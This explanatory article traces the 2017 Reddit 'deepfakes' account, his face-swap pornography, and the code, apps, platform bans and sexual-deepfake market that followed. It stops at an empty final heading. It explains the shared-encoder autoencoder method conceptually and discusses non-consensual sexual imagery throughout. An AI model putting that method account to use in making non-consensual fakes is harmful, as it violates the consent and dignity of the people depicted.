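# The Reddit user "deepfakes" and the 2017–2018 rise and ban of face-swap pornography

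## Who was "deepfakes", and what did he post in 2017?

In the last months of 2017, an anonymous person using the name "deepfakes" posted a series of pornographic videos to Reddit, an American discussion website. A computer program trained on photographs and footage of famous women, mostly actresses, had placed their faces over those of pornographic performers. None of the famous women had agreed to it. Samantha Cole, a reporter for Motherboard, the technology site of the magazine Vice, described the videos in an article of 11 December 2017. By late January thousands of people had subscribed to a forum for them, and in early February 2018 Reddit and several other companies banned the videos. The word "deepfake", taken from the account name, at first meant a face-swapped pornographic video made with deep learning, and now covers any realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio of a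 person.

Reddit is made up of many forums called subreddits, each devoted to one subject and run by volunteers, with names written as r/name. Users post under names they choose, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. They do not have to give their real names, so other users know an account only by what it posts.

The videos were made with deep learning, a technique in which software learns a task from examples. The programmer sets up a neural network, a large web of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, and feeds it examples. After each batch, the software adjusts the numbers so that its output comes a little closer to the right one. Writing such software from scratch is hard, but by 2017 hardly anyone had to, because companies and researchers had published open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that anyone can download, use and change for free. The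 two relevant here are TensorFlow, which Google released, and Keras, which makes TensorFlow easier to use.

### Fake pictures before deep learning

People were selling fake sexual pictures of real women in the nineteenth century. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* cites an 1891 report from Chicago about the arrest of a gang that sold fake nude images of society women, and a 1905 report about blackmailers who threatened to circulate "indecent trick photographs". The bill in the title, however, was a response to souvenir shops in Washington that sold tourists fake photographs of themselves with President Taft, one of which a wanted man had reportedly used to win his victims' trust. The bill would have made it a crime to make, sell, publish or show an untrue photograph of anyone without their prior permission, punishable by up to six months in jail. The Senate seems never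 to have voted on it.

Image-editing software later let anyone with a home computer make such fakes. Users of the Reddit forums r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes had for years shared stills that put the faces of celebrities and well-known YouTubers on the bodies of porn performers, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018).

Other communities made similar composites for other reasons. Popova's *Reading out of context*, a study of pornographic deepfakes and celebrity, describes "slash manips", erotic stills that circulate among writers and readers of fan fiction, most of whom are women or non-binary. The makers often change the background and clothing and put a character's name in the title so that viewers see the character rather than the actor, whereas the images on r/CelebFakes were meant to show the celebrity.

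These hobbies dealt in still images. A convincing picture requires matching one face for angle, light and expression, but ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second requires matching 250, with smooth movement from each to the next. Before 2017, that took a film studio with a large budget. "deepfakes" brought video to a forum that had previously shared stills, and as far as anyone could tell, he worked alone.

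### What Cole reported

Journalists at Motherboard learned of the videos from a Twitter message. One of Cole's colleagues recalled in 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* that someone who had seen a clip on Reddit sent him the message. The clip was a short loop from the start of a pornographic video, and the woman in it had the face of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*. Cole traced the clip to its maker and wrote to him.

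Cole's report, headlined "AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All Fucked", opened with the Gadot video. She noted that the face sometimes failed to follow the movement of the head and looked not quite human, so the video might fool a casual viewer but not a careful one. The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018) also called the early videos believable but not quite convincing. Cole's colleague remembered the clip as shockingly realistic for its time, but he never thought Gadot had made such a film, if only because so prominent a star would hardly do so and let a stranger release it on Reddit. The video is therefore a poor example of deception, and whatever wrong it did Gadot did not depend on anyone believing it was real.

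By the time of the report, the user had also posted videos with the faces of Scarlett Johansson, Maisie Williams, Taylor Swift and Aubrey Plaza. Later, The Next Web listed Emma Watson among the early targets, and The Week's *Deepfakes*, from the time of the ban, included Daisy Ridley. By then many other people were making such videos, so "deepfakes" himself may not have made the ones of people named only in later articles.

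He told Cole that his software used several open-source libraries, including Keras and TensorFlow, and that he had collected the women's faces from Google image search, stock photographs and YouTube. These materials were public and inexpensive. Famous women were the easiest people to target with a program that learned from pictures, because an actress's work leaves thousands of sharp, well-lit pictures of her face in public view, taken from many angles.

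Cole asked Alex Champandard, an artificial intelligence researcher, how difficult the work was. He said it was no longer rocket science, and that an ordinary consumer graphics card could process such a video in hours and a computer's main processor could do it in days. His estimate of the computing time was accurate, but it left out the skill and patience the job took. Six weeks later, The Next Web judged that technical difficulties had at first kept most amateurs from using the method. In an essay for Vice later in 2018, Cole wrote that it required a good computer and a high tolerance for failure, and described the smeared and twisted faces that resulted when the training went wrong. She also wrote that it took hundreds of images of a face, whereas 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* (2024) put the number in the thousands. In December 2017,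 a capable hobbyist could make such a video at home, but most people could not. That changed in January 2018, when a different Reddit user released FakeApp, a free program that ran the method without any programming.

### What he said about himself

Nearly everything known about the person behind the account comes from a short exchange with Cole, conducted only through Reddit's private messages. "I'm just a programmer who has an interest in machine learning," he wrote in his first reply, adding that he was not a professional researcher. He declined to give his name because he wanted to avoid public scrutiny.

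That is very little information, and most of it is his own description of himself. The videos confirm that he could program, but they aren't evidence of where he worked, what he had studied, or even that the account belonged to one person. Cole refers to the user as "he"; Complex (2018) did the same in January but admitted that it was a bet.

Cole found him posting on a public forum and "quietly" pursuing what he treated as a hobby. He readily answered questions about his method, but stopped replying after the story spread. Cole thought he had become uncomfortable with how large his creation had grown. That is a guess, though a reasonable one from the only reporter known to have corresponded with him.

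Toward the end, she asked whether he worried that his hobby might someday be used to hurt people. He said no. He reasoned that any technology can be used to do harm, and he saw nothing bad in more ordinary people taking up machine learning research.

The first half of this answer is true of technology in general but does not address his own use of it. It treats the harm as something a later user with worse motives might cause. But the videos he had already posted were sexual images of real, recognisable women who had not consented to them, made from recordings of performers who had not consented either.

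The second half is more persuasive. Amateurs do learn by building things, and free tools have let many people into a field that might otherwise have stayed with universities and large companies. Still, people can learn to swap faces without making pornography. In late January 2018 another Reddit user, "derpfakes", was putting Nicolas Cage's face into scenes from *Man of Steel* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and the same forum loved the results. As far as anyone reported, Cage had not been asked either, but the clips were not sexual.

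A better defence than the one "deepfakes" gave is that he posted in a forum for fakes, to people who knew they were looking at fakes. Popova, who studied two of the sites that took over after Reddit's ban, found that the deepfake makers there formed small communities, made some effort to label their videos and keep them within the group, and showed little interest in the private person behind the celebrity. If the same was true of r/CelebFakes in 2017, "deepfakes" was not trying to pass anything off as real, and he may have seen the actress's face as raw material and hardly thought about her.

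This may not help him much. Popova studies what makers and viewers get out of such videos, and expressly leaves aside whether celebrities may rightly feel violated by them. Videos posted to a public subreddit can also spread beyond it, as the Gadot clip did when it reached a journalist's phone through Twitter before Motherboard had published anything about it. Labelling the videos "fake" addresses deception, but the complaint against him was about consent. The women whose faces he used never had the chance to ask for privacy, although he asked for it himself and Cole respected his request by not trying to name him in print.

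### When r/deepfakes began

Accounts disagree about who opened r/deepfakes, the forum for the videos, and when. If the user founded it in early November, he was gathering an audience under his own username well before any reporter found him. If admirers founded it after Cole's article, he looks more like a hobbyist caught up in events, and the press unintentionally helped gather the audience.

Know Your Meme's *Deepfakes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, gives the most exact date, stating that the user created the subreddit on 2 November 2017 to share his videos. Its only reference is the subreddit's own page, which is no longer available, so readers can't use it to check the date or see whether it also named a founder. A date this precise probably came from a definite source, and an editor could have copied it from the page before the ban, since Reddit normally displayed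 a forum's creation date there.

Timothy Anderson, of Stanford University's electrical engineering department, gives the same day but does not say who created the forum. He may not be confirming the date independently, since he and the encyclopedia's editors could have used the same source, or one could have relied on the other. Anderson adds that the forum quickly drew several thousand visitors and gained wide attention after Motherboard featured it. That order of events fits Motherboard's follow-up of 24 January much better than Cole's December article, which was about a single user posting elsewhere.

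Two more accounts credit the user with creating the subreddit. Volkert and Ajder (2020), in *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, state that he did so in November 2017, but they cite no source, and their article begins by saying that deepfakes first emerged in December. Complex named him as the founder in January 2018, when anyone could still inspect the forum, which counts in its favour. But Complex gave no date, and it was retelling Motherboard's follow-up.

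Motherboard's own account, in its 7 February 2018 news story about the ban, differs. It says that the user posted his work to r/CelebFakes, and that fans of his videos created r/deepfakes in the weeks after Motherboard discovered him. Motherboard's journalists were closer to the events than anyone else who wrote about them. Cole's later essay is consistent with their account, saying that in December his work was popular only on a subreddit for doctored stills. But the news story gives the founding only one sentence of background, with no date or founder's name. Reporters who saw many users join in December might also have missed that r/deepfakes had existed, nearly empty, since November.

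The remaining evidence comes from the forum's own posts. In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) retrieved 1,256 discussion threads from r/deepfakes through Pushshift, a service that kept copies of Reddit posts. The earliest dates from 14 December 2017, three days after Cole's article, and the latest from 7 February 2018, the day of the ban. They therefore treat December as the forum's first month of activity, but warn that the archive is incomplete and that they do not know how many posts disappeared before Pushshift could copy them. The forum was thus in use by 14 December at the latest, and earlier posts may be missing. If fans did found it in response to the article, they did so within three days.

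Most of this fits if somebody, quite possibly the user, registered r/deepfakes on 2 November and the subreddit stayed mostly idle until Motherboard's article sent people looking for more. The encyclopedia would then be right about the date, and Motherboard about who turned the subreddit into a community. This is conjecture, because the archive that Timmerman and colleagues used has nothing from the six weeks in between. Reddit's internal records would presumably settle the question. The user's posting history might have done so too, but the "deepfakes" account was empty by the time of *BLADERUNNER* (2022), a paper on countering AI-generated faces.

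## How did the face swap work, and how did others come to use it?

The program remained available after the "deepfakes" account was gone because its author had released the code for free in December 2017. Other programmers have since analyzed and explained it, and anyone can now learn far more about how it works than about who wrote it.

### One encoder and two decoders

The program is built around an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The encoder does the compressing and the decoder does the rebuilding. An anonymous tutorial on GitHub, a website where programmers publish and collaborate on code, compares the process to zipping a file, except that an autoencoder gives back an approximation of the original rather than an exact copy.

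Suppose A is an actress and B is the performer in a video. Training one autoencoder on A's face and another on B's, then compressing a frame of B with the second and rebuilding it with the first, does not work. Zucconi explains in *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes* that two networks trained separately learn different codes. A number that records how far the mouth is open in one code might record the light on the left cheek in the other, so neither decoder can correctly rebuild a face from the other network's code.

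"deepfakes" got around this by using a single encoder, E, for both people, and a separate decoder for each, D_A and D_B. Training adjusts all of them to make this total as small as possible:

|D_A(E(w(x_A))) − x_A| + |D_B(E(w(x_B))) − x_B|

Here x_A is a picture of A's face, cropped and lined up in a standard position, x_B is the same for B, and w is a random distortion of the picture. The bars mean that the software compares the rebuilt picture with the original number by number and adds up the differences. The tutorial uses crops of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 12,288 numbers. It describes the encoder's output as a smaller representation consisting of 512 grids of 8 by 8. But that is 32,768 numbers, more than went in, so any real compression must happen at a narrower point inside the network.

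D_A is trained only on A's pictures and D_B only on B's, but the encoder is trained on both, so its code has to work for both faces. The efficient solution is for the code to record what varies in the same way for both, such as the angle of the head and the expression, and for each decoder to supply its own person's features. The formula does not guarantee this. Zucconi says only that it happens if the network has generalised well enough, and that it works best when the two subjects are alike. He used the same technique to turn apples into kiwis, but doubts that it would turn a face into a fruit.

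To make the swap, the program feeds a frame of B to the encoder and passes the code to A's decoder, which outputs D_A(E(x_B)). The result should be A's face with B's pose and expression. Training uses no examples of correct swaps, which usually don't exist for two real people.

The distortion helps bridge that gap. The program warps each crop slightly at random before compressing it, but compares the result with the unwarped original, so D_A gets a lot of practice in turning a warped A into a normal one. According to a note in the tutorial, which its author credits to the unnamed writers of the original implementation, the network then "treats face B as if its a warped A" and corrects it, which it might not be able to do without the distortion. This explanation is plausible and comes from people who knew the code, but they don't report testing the network without the distortion.

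The faces tended to be blurry. A short code can't store every eyelash and pore, and where a detail is missing, the model keeps the pixel-by-pixel error low by producing something between the possibilities, which looks smeared. The small crops made this worse. If a face fills 256 by 256 pixels of a video frame, each pixel of a 64 by 64 output has to cover sixteen pixels of the frame. A January 2018 article from The Register, carried in Zeus News' *FYI*, describes countless threads on r/deepfakes in which people posted results or asked how to sharpen faces and line up eyebrows.

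The original program did not use a generative adversarial network (GAN), although people often say the first deepfakes came from one. In a GAN, one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and the first improves by fooling the second. The original program had no such second network, and the total above contains no reward for fooling one. The tutorial recommends GANs for getting better results than a plain autoencoder can produce. Motherboard's correction to Cole's December article concerns a different supposed origin, research by the chip maker Nvidia on image translation, in which software turns one kind of picture into another. The user's method resembled that research, but nobody had shown that it was an application of it.

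### The code and FakeApp

By 15 December 2017, four days after Cole's report, another user had put the program on GitHub and copied in a message from "deepfakes", according to Ecosyste.ms' *deepfakes_faceswap*, an entry in an index of open-source software. In the message, "deepfakes" called the code "embarrassingly simple" and said he saw no point in keeping it secret. He trusted the community to "finish the rest of the owl", a reference to a joke about drawing lessons that go straight from two circles to a finished bird. The project folder takes up less than nine kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of text. "Deepfakes" also offered a much larger package that included training pictures and an already trained model.

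Within days of defending amateur machine learning to Cole, "deepfakes" gave amateurs his own program to start with. By January 2025, GitHub users had made 1,006 copies of that one repository to work on.

The person who uploaded the code soon stopped maintaining it. Other programmers complained that simple errors went unfixed for days, and started a project called Faceswap under a GitHub account that they named "deepfakes". They called this a "friendly typosquat", meaning that they had taken a name people would look for before someone with worse intentions did. They also wanted to credit the original author, and offered to give him the account if he asked. They state at the top of the project's page that he does not run it.

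The code still required a user to install several pieces of software and type commands, work that FakeApp then did for them. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates the app to early January 2018, while Cole, in VICE's *Deepfakes were created as a way to own women's bodies*, says mid-January and credits people in the deepfake forums in general. The developer went by "deepfakeapp" on Reddit, and the name's similarity to "deepfakes" misled some journalists. Highsnobiety, for instance, reported that "deepfakes" had made the app himself.

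FakeApp's developer told The Register that he and "deepfakes" were different people. The Register still thought that the two had collaborated to some degree, while The Next Web reported that they had no connection. Neither publication gave evidence. Since "deepfakes" had already published his code, the developer could have built the app without speaking to him.

Cole wrote about the videos again on 24 January, under a headline saying that everyone was now making them. Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018) relayed her finding that thousands of people were doing so. The targets were no longer only entertainers. The Next Web mentions a pornographic video with the face of a member of Catalonia's parliament. The videos had also spread beyond the forum. A celebrity pornography site was showing one with Emma Watson's face, described as a never-before-seen clip that "appears to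 feature" her.

Deborah Johnson, an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, told Cole that the technique was new because it was, or soon would be, available to everybody. She had first considered how believable the videos were becoming, but noted that people had not always been able to tell what was real before either.

FakeApp's developer told The Register that he meant to bring face swapping to people without a technical background, and told Motherboard that he hoped to reduce the process to choosing a video, downloading a ready-made model of a face and pressing one button. He accepted that nobody could stop some people from abusing the app. Although the forum was best known for putting actresses into pornography without their consent, he was optimistic that the community would go on making mostly "creative, innovative, and positive work", and gave a recreation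 of Princess Leia from a *Star Wars* film as an example.

The promised one-button version was not yet available in January. A short clip took 8 to 12 hours to make, not counting the time spent gathering pictures of the target. Even so, by the developer's own later count, the program was downloaded 120,000 times. That total includes people who tried it once and gave up, and people who made harmless clips. Still, it suggests that many more people wanted such a tool than could have run the original code.

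In February he damaged his standing with that audience by including a miner in version 2.2 of FakeApp, which used the spare power of users' computers to earn him cryptocurrency. Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes FakeApp tool (briefly) includes cryptominer* (2018) reports that the miner ran while the app was training a model, when users were unlikely to notice the extra load, and that it came back on whenever they restarted the program. The developer called it an optional donation feature worth about $10 a week. He had announced it inside the app but forgotten to mention it on the website, and he removed it after a day of angry posts. FakeApp was free, but unlike Faceswap it did not come with source code, so users had to take his word for what it did.

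### The argument over open code

Faceswap's developers make their case for open code in a manifesto on the project's page. They write that before "deepfakes", face-swapping research existed in confusing fragments that only specialists could use. By their account, he combined these into a working program, and people immediately used it to make porn. They say it was also the first AI code that anyone could download and learn from by experimenting. That is doubtful, since Keras and TensorFlow were already free, though a program with such a visible result may well have attracted people those libraries had not. The developers state that Faceswap is not for creating porn or for changing faces without consent, and promise "zero tolerance" of anyone who uses it unethically.

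An academic case study of the project on GitHub concluded that the deepfakes project had intentionally spread to spaces with limited moderation, which had allowed the creation of non-consensual pornography to continue. On that view, Reddit's ban closed the audience's meeting place but let development of the software continue. The manifesto is not much of an answer to this criticism, because stating the software's purpose does not prevent anyone from using it for something else.

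For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues asked eleven members of an open-source deepfake project what they thought they could do about misuse of the software. They do not name the project, but it had a public ethical statement much like Faceswap's. The interviewees were all men and included developers, moderators and users. Most of the interviews lasted about an hour.

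Many of them felt that they had little control, and they most often gave the licence as the reason. The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use, copy and change the code for any purpose, as long as published versions carry the same terms. Free-software advocates call the right to use a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". One leader said of misuse that "we can't do anything about that". Widder and colleagues point out that he had helped choose the licence, although by the time they spoke to him, changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors.

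The leaders had discussed adding a filter to block pornographic material and a watermark to mark the output as fake. They decided against both because anyone who could read the code could remove them. One leader also feared that users would move to an unfiltered copy run by people with no ethical rules. Several said that if their project closed, others would take its place.

One participant disagreed. People who want to make abusive pornography, he said, "just want the end result" and are not interested in how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it. The history of FakeApp supports him. The code had been free since December, but Cole found thousands of people making videos only in January, when an app removed the need to handle it. Publicity must account for some of the growth. Still, if having to install a few libraries kept many people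 out, a filter that took some skill to remove might have done so too. The leaders were right that they could not prevent every misuse, but they could have made it less common.

Instead, they refused to help. They banned people who asked for advice on making porn, and forbade even discussing it in the project's chat rooms. This required little of the project and probably put some people off, since beginners depend on advice. But it had limits. One leader said he sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the software's crash reports, and that he tried not to read those details because he needed the reports to fix bugs. "You could argue that I should ban people as soon as I see" them, he admitted. This fell short of zero tolerance, even though Widder and colleagues had approached the project because its members were unusually willing to talk about ethics.

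The contributors also defended open code by saying that others can check it. One recalled a closed-source face-swap app, which sounds like FakeApp, whose author had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it. Widder and colleagues agree that open code helps with harms caused by faults in the code, because readers can find and fix them. But when someone makes a sexual video of a woman without her consent, the code is working as designed, and publishing it doesn't reveal how people use it.

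Some contributors went further and argued that more deepfakes would benefit the public by teaching people not to trust video. In January 2018, a member of r/deepfakes quoted by Sophos News had similarly argued that once fakes are everywhere, victims of revenge porn can dismiss even a real recording as fake. This might spare some people from blackmail, but it does nothing about the lack of consent, and it would let people dismiss genuine recordings of wrongdoing just as easily.

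### What GitHub did

GitHub had more power over these projects than their contributors tended to admit. At some point before 2022, it began requiring users to log in to see the project that Widder and colleagues studied. Google had also dropped the project from its search results. One leader said the public ethical statement was a response to these measures. He removed pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition for lifting the login requirement. The contributors also had principles of their own, but GitHub's pressure had changed how a supposedly uncontrollable project was run.

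For years GitHub acted case by case. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, an app designed to produce nude images of women from clothed photographs, and told Motherboard that it investigated reports of abuse but did not monitor uploads. It proposed a general rule only in 2024, in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. The rule would ban projects that "are designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" making non-consensual intimate images or disinformation. GitHub wanted to keep research code with both good and bad uses, and compared this to its malware policy, which lets security researchers share dangerous code for study but forbids projects that do active harm.

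Users had thirty days to comment. In GitHub's discussion, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one user asked about Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator that many people already used to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee replied that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools. The user had expected this answer and thought the exemption would leave the policy largely ineffective.

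The rule took effect after the comment period. An early case appears in the same discussion, where the developer of DeepFaceLab, another face-swap program, wrote that GitHub was going to remove his project in three days. Staff replied that they did not want to drive such research out of public view and would give him more time. But they said projects must not link to sites that promote non-consensual sexual images. By his account, GitHub's support team told him to remove his links to MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes. He protested that the links led only to the site's forum, and said he would offer his next program only to selected customers.

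The National Center on Sexual Exploitation says in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that GitHub removed DeepFaceLab altogether, and credits its own supporters with the change of policy. The discussion shows only a threat of removal followed by a request for edits. The edits still mattered, because a link from a popular program to a forum full of experienced makers gives a beginner much the same help that Faceswap's moderators refused to give.

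GitHub has since rewritten the rule as *Synthetic media and AI tools*, which covers large language models as well as media tools. It lists sexual material involving minors and terrorist content alongside sexual images made without consent, and no longer mentions disinformation. GitHub says it judges a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it, where its links lead and what kind of support they give. Ecosyste.ms was still collecting data from the repository of the 2017 code in January 2025, more than seven months after the first version of the rule came into force. GitHub seems to have allowed the code, or else nobody reported it.

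By then, people who wanted sexual fakes needed face-swap code less. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained AI models. The study found that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman in response to a plain written request.

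## Why did Reddit and other platforms ban the videos, and what did the bans do?

The subreddit r/deepfakes grew from about 15,000 subscribers in late January 2018, shortly after FakeApp came out, to about 90,000 two weeks later. Hern (2018), in *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community*, attributes the growth to the app. A member of a later deepfake site, quoted by Timmerman and colleagues, gave more credit to journalists, saying "it was BECAUSE of the media" that 100,000 people had tuned in. Both probably helped. Most subscribers seem only to have watched, since the surviving archive contains posts from about 1,500 accounts, fewer than 2% of the final number of subscribers.

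### What people posted on r/deepfakes

A member of Timmerman's team read the 1,256 archived threads and sorted them by topic. Technical matters, such as software errors, accounted for 49.2%. Another 17.6% were requests, in which users named someone they wanted to see in a video or asked which performer would suit a face, and 11.4% were general discussion. Only 4.2% were for sharing finished videos.

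That last figure is surprising for a forum known for its videos, and it is probably too low. The text of many posts was already gone when Pushshift copied them, so the researcher often had to label threads by title alone. Vague titles left 129 threads, about one in ten, without a label. Timmerman and colleagues give the example "A few tests", which sounds like somebody posting a result. The archive also lacks the comments from the forum's last month, when it was growing fastest. Pushshift counted about 10,000 comments across all threads but kept the text of only about 4,600.

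The longest discussions were about ethics. The 27 threads on the subject averaged 31.1 comments, compared with 8.3 for technical threads and 4.1 for requests. Members evidently knew the objection to what they were doing and wanted to argue about it. It is unknown how many accepted the objection, because the archive was too fragmentary for the researchers to analyse the arguments. They could analyse the arguments on MrDeepFakes, the site that later took over part of the audience, where a vocal group thought it wrong to make pornography of people without their consent. Others replied that a video does no direct harm, or that people had been doing the same thing with pictures for decades.

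### The bans of January and February 2018

The chat service Discord acted first. On Friday 26 January it closed a group called "deepfakes", where about 150 users had been logged in earlier that day, according to Sophos's *Deepfakes AI celebrity porn channel shut down by Discord*. The company cited its policy against revenge porn and said that non-consensual pornography "warrants an instant shut down". It reportedly acted only after the news site Business Insider asked about the group. The group's rules allowed videos of celebrities and public figures but not of "amateurs" or children. Sophos's writer objected that this treated famous women as people whose images anyone could use.

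Gfycat hosted short clips that people then posted on Reddit. It was already deleting face-swapped clips by 31 January 2018, when The Next Web published *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit*. Gfycat gave a much vaguer reason than Discord did. According to the BBC's *Deepfake porn videos deleted from internet by Gfycat*, the company said only that its terms allowed it to remove content "that we find objectionable". Gfycat accepted other adult material, so it was not objecting to pornography in general, but its statement did not mention consent.

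Pornhub told Motherboard of its ban on Tuesday 6 February, and Twitter's was public by the next day, as The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) reported. According to Sophos' *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub*, Pornhub classed deepfakes with revenge porn, as content published without a person's consent. Twitter prohibited intimate images "produced or distributed without their consent" and said it would suspend the original posters and any account devoted to such material. Pornhub's ban was weaker than it sounded because the company removed videos once it became aware of them, which in practice meant after users flagged them.

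Reddit closed r/deepfakes at around 1 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 7 February, after saying nothing for weeks. That morning, the forum's volunteer moderators had told subscribers that they would ban videos with the faces of minors and report whoever posted them. The forum's rules already barred videos of people who were not celebrities. DW reported that visitors now found a notice that the forum had broken the site's rules, "specifically our policy against involuntary pornography".

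### What Reddit changed

Until that day, Reddit had a single rule covering both involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors, which it then split in two. The new rule on involuntary pornography banned sharing sexual or nude images of a person "apparently created or posted without their permission, including depictions that have been faked". Hern noted that it also banned posting ordinary pictures of someone for the purpose "of faking explicit content or soliciting 'lookalike' pornography". This second part covered much of what people did on r/deepfakes, whose archive has about four times as many request threads as threads sharing finished videos.

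Some members had expected the forum to survive because Reddit did not store the videos. Vice explained that members uploaded them to Gfycat, Sendvid or Imgur and posted links. That argument was weak under the new rule, which covered dissemination, because a link helps spread a video wherever the file is stored.

In practice, the change went further than the existing ban, although Sophos called it a clarification. Reddit closed r/deepfakes along with r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, which it had left alone under the old rule. It left up r/SFWdeepfakes (for "safe for work" videos), r/videofakes and r/FakeApp, which contained no pornography, so people could still go to Reddit for help with FakeApp.

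Enforcement depended heavily on the people in the images. Reddit told users that it would rely on "first-party reports" to identify material made without consent, while taking context into account, according to The Week. A woman therefore had to discover a fake of herself before she could report it. Still, the rule gave her a way to complain that copyright law did not. Charles Duan of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Motherboard that the maker of the original pornographic video had the solid copyright claim, not the woman whose face was added.

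Reddit said it wanted to be a more welcoming place for all its users, but that does not explain why it acted on that day, eight weeks after Cole's first article. *Dealing with deepfakes* (Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli, 2021) analysed 582 comments under Reddit's announcement using situational crime prevention, a criminology framework that looks for ways to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding. Commenters found the change sudden and poorly reasoned, and complained that Reddit enforced its rules inconsistently, without transparency, and only in reaction to harm. They also criticised Reddit for rigidly defending free expression, even for illegal and demeaning content.

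Kikerpill and colleagues conclude that Reddit's enforcement seems to depend more on outside influences, such as press attention and money, than on any commitment to reducing harm. Commenters' complaints are weak evidence of Reddit's motives because commenters cannot see inside the company, but the timing of the ban is consistent with this conclusion. Four other companies had already acted, one of them after a reporter's question, and the BBC described Reddit as under growing pressure. Reddit had responded similarly to Celebgate, the theft of celebrities' nude photographs. According to Sophos, it banned the forum devoted to those pictures amid the outcry, and in 2015 it admitted that it had failed on privacy and let ordinary people request removals too.

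### Whether the bans worked

The companies did not remove every copy. Vice later found well-known deepfakes of Scarlett Johansson, Maisie Williams and Taylor Swift still at their original Gfycat addresses, although Gfycat had announced an AI-assisted way to deal with fake videos.

The bans scattered the audience. Members had started looking for other sites before Reddit's ban on 7 February, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists 4chan, 8chan, Voat, Telegram and Discord among the places where deepfake communities have gathered. MrDeepFakes, which became the largest such community, opened on 15 February with a video section and a discussion forum. In August 2018, a member wrote on the forum that "the community lost a lot of its members" in the bans and that another replacement site had just closed.

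Post counts support him. From January 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes at its peak in January 2018. That implies a peak of roughly 7,600 posts. The archive is missing threads, so the real peak was probably higher and the new forum's share even smaller.

But posts are a poor measure of how many videos people made or watched. Viewers don't have to post, and makers have fewer questions once they know the software. Han, Li and colleagues counted 43,350 posts on the forum in late 2023 (*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, 2024). Timmerman and colleagues had collected about 26,000 by August 2021, which implies around 650 a month in between. The two teams gathered their data separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people were posting no more than before. Meanwhile, public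 requests for videos more than tripled, and by November 2023 the videos on the site had over 1.5 billion views.

Timmerman and colleagues conclude from the episode that suppressing discussion across the board "may result in the opposite of the intended outcome". Reddit's ban had removed a source of both technical help and pornography, and both re-formed on one site, MrDeepFakes. People who wanted to learn face swapping for film work then ended up among members who mostly wanted pornography. Of 30 YouTube tutorials the team sampled, 17 linked to programs whose project pages linked to MrDeepFakes. Members of the site told one another that any other host would eventually ban them, even for harmless work. The trade in videos also grew, from about seven direct requests for paid videos a month on r/deepfakes to 70 in the paid section of MrDeepFakes in August 2021.

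Timmerman and colleagues make a good case that learners were drawn to MrDeepFakes, a pornography site. It is less clear whether Reddit could have prevented this, because r/SFWdeepfakes and r/FakeApp had stayed open. They themselves ask why people with acceptable technical questions preferred that site.

The ban is harder to blame for the growth in paid requests. r/deepfakes lasted about two months, and its subscribers increased sixfold in the last two weeks, so nobody can say how much trade it would have had by 2021 if Reddit had left it alone. Han and colleagues also describe MrDeepFakes as little used in its first few years. Its rapid growth began in 2021, along with a general rise in Google searches for deepfakes, and a backlash against the ban should have appeared sooner. More likely, the makers lost most of their audience for about three years because of the ban. It also left those who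 continued on a site run by people who wanted them there.

### The market on MrDeepFakes

By November 2023, the site had almost 43,000 videos, posted by 1,880 users. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often in them, and 95.3% were women. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, defined partly as people with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram or a similar number elsewhere. The researchers could find no account that met the minimum for 271 of the 1,942 (14%), and 29 had no online presence at all. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 newscasters from Guatemala, who had few or no followers on social media. The researchers could be overcounting, because some of the 271 may have deleted their accounts, perhaps because of the videos. But they could also be undercounting, because they checked only the more frequent targets, and obscure people are more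 likely to appear just once.

Customers who could not find the video they wanted could order one in the forum. Han and colleagues found 830 threads offering payment and read a random sample of 263. Nearly a quarter of these buyers wrote openly about their own sexual pleasure. A few wanted to humiliate the woman. In 7% of the threads, buyers presented the order as a service to the community, and some addressed the makers as artists. The researchers had not seen community service given as a motive in earlier accounts of online abuse.

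Most buyers and sellers settled the price in private. The 58 posts that gave a price averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. A moderator had suggested the $1,500 as the fee for a film effects artist to do by hand a scene he thought AI could not manage. Moderators also warned customers that anything under about $50 would be poor work.

Eight of the sampled requests broke the rules by asking for videos of people the buyers said were not celebrities. One buyer requested a video of his partner, and later thanked the seller for completing it within a week from just a few photos. The moderators did not remove the request. r/deepfakes had also banned the faces of private people, but it is unclear whether its volunteers would have followed that rule once money was involved.

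### The closure of MrDeepFakes

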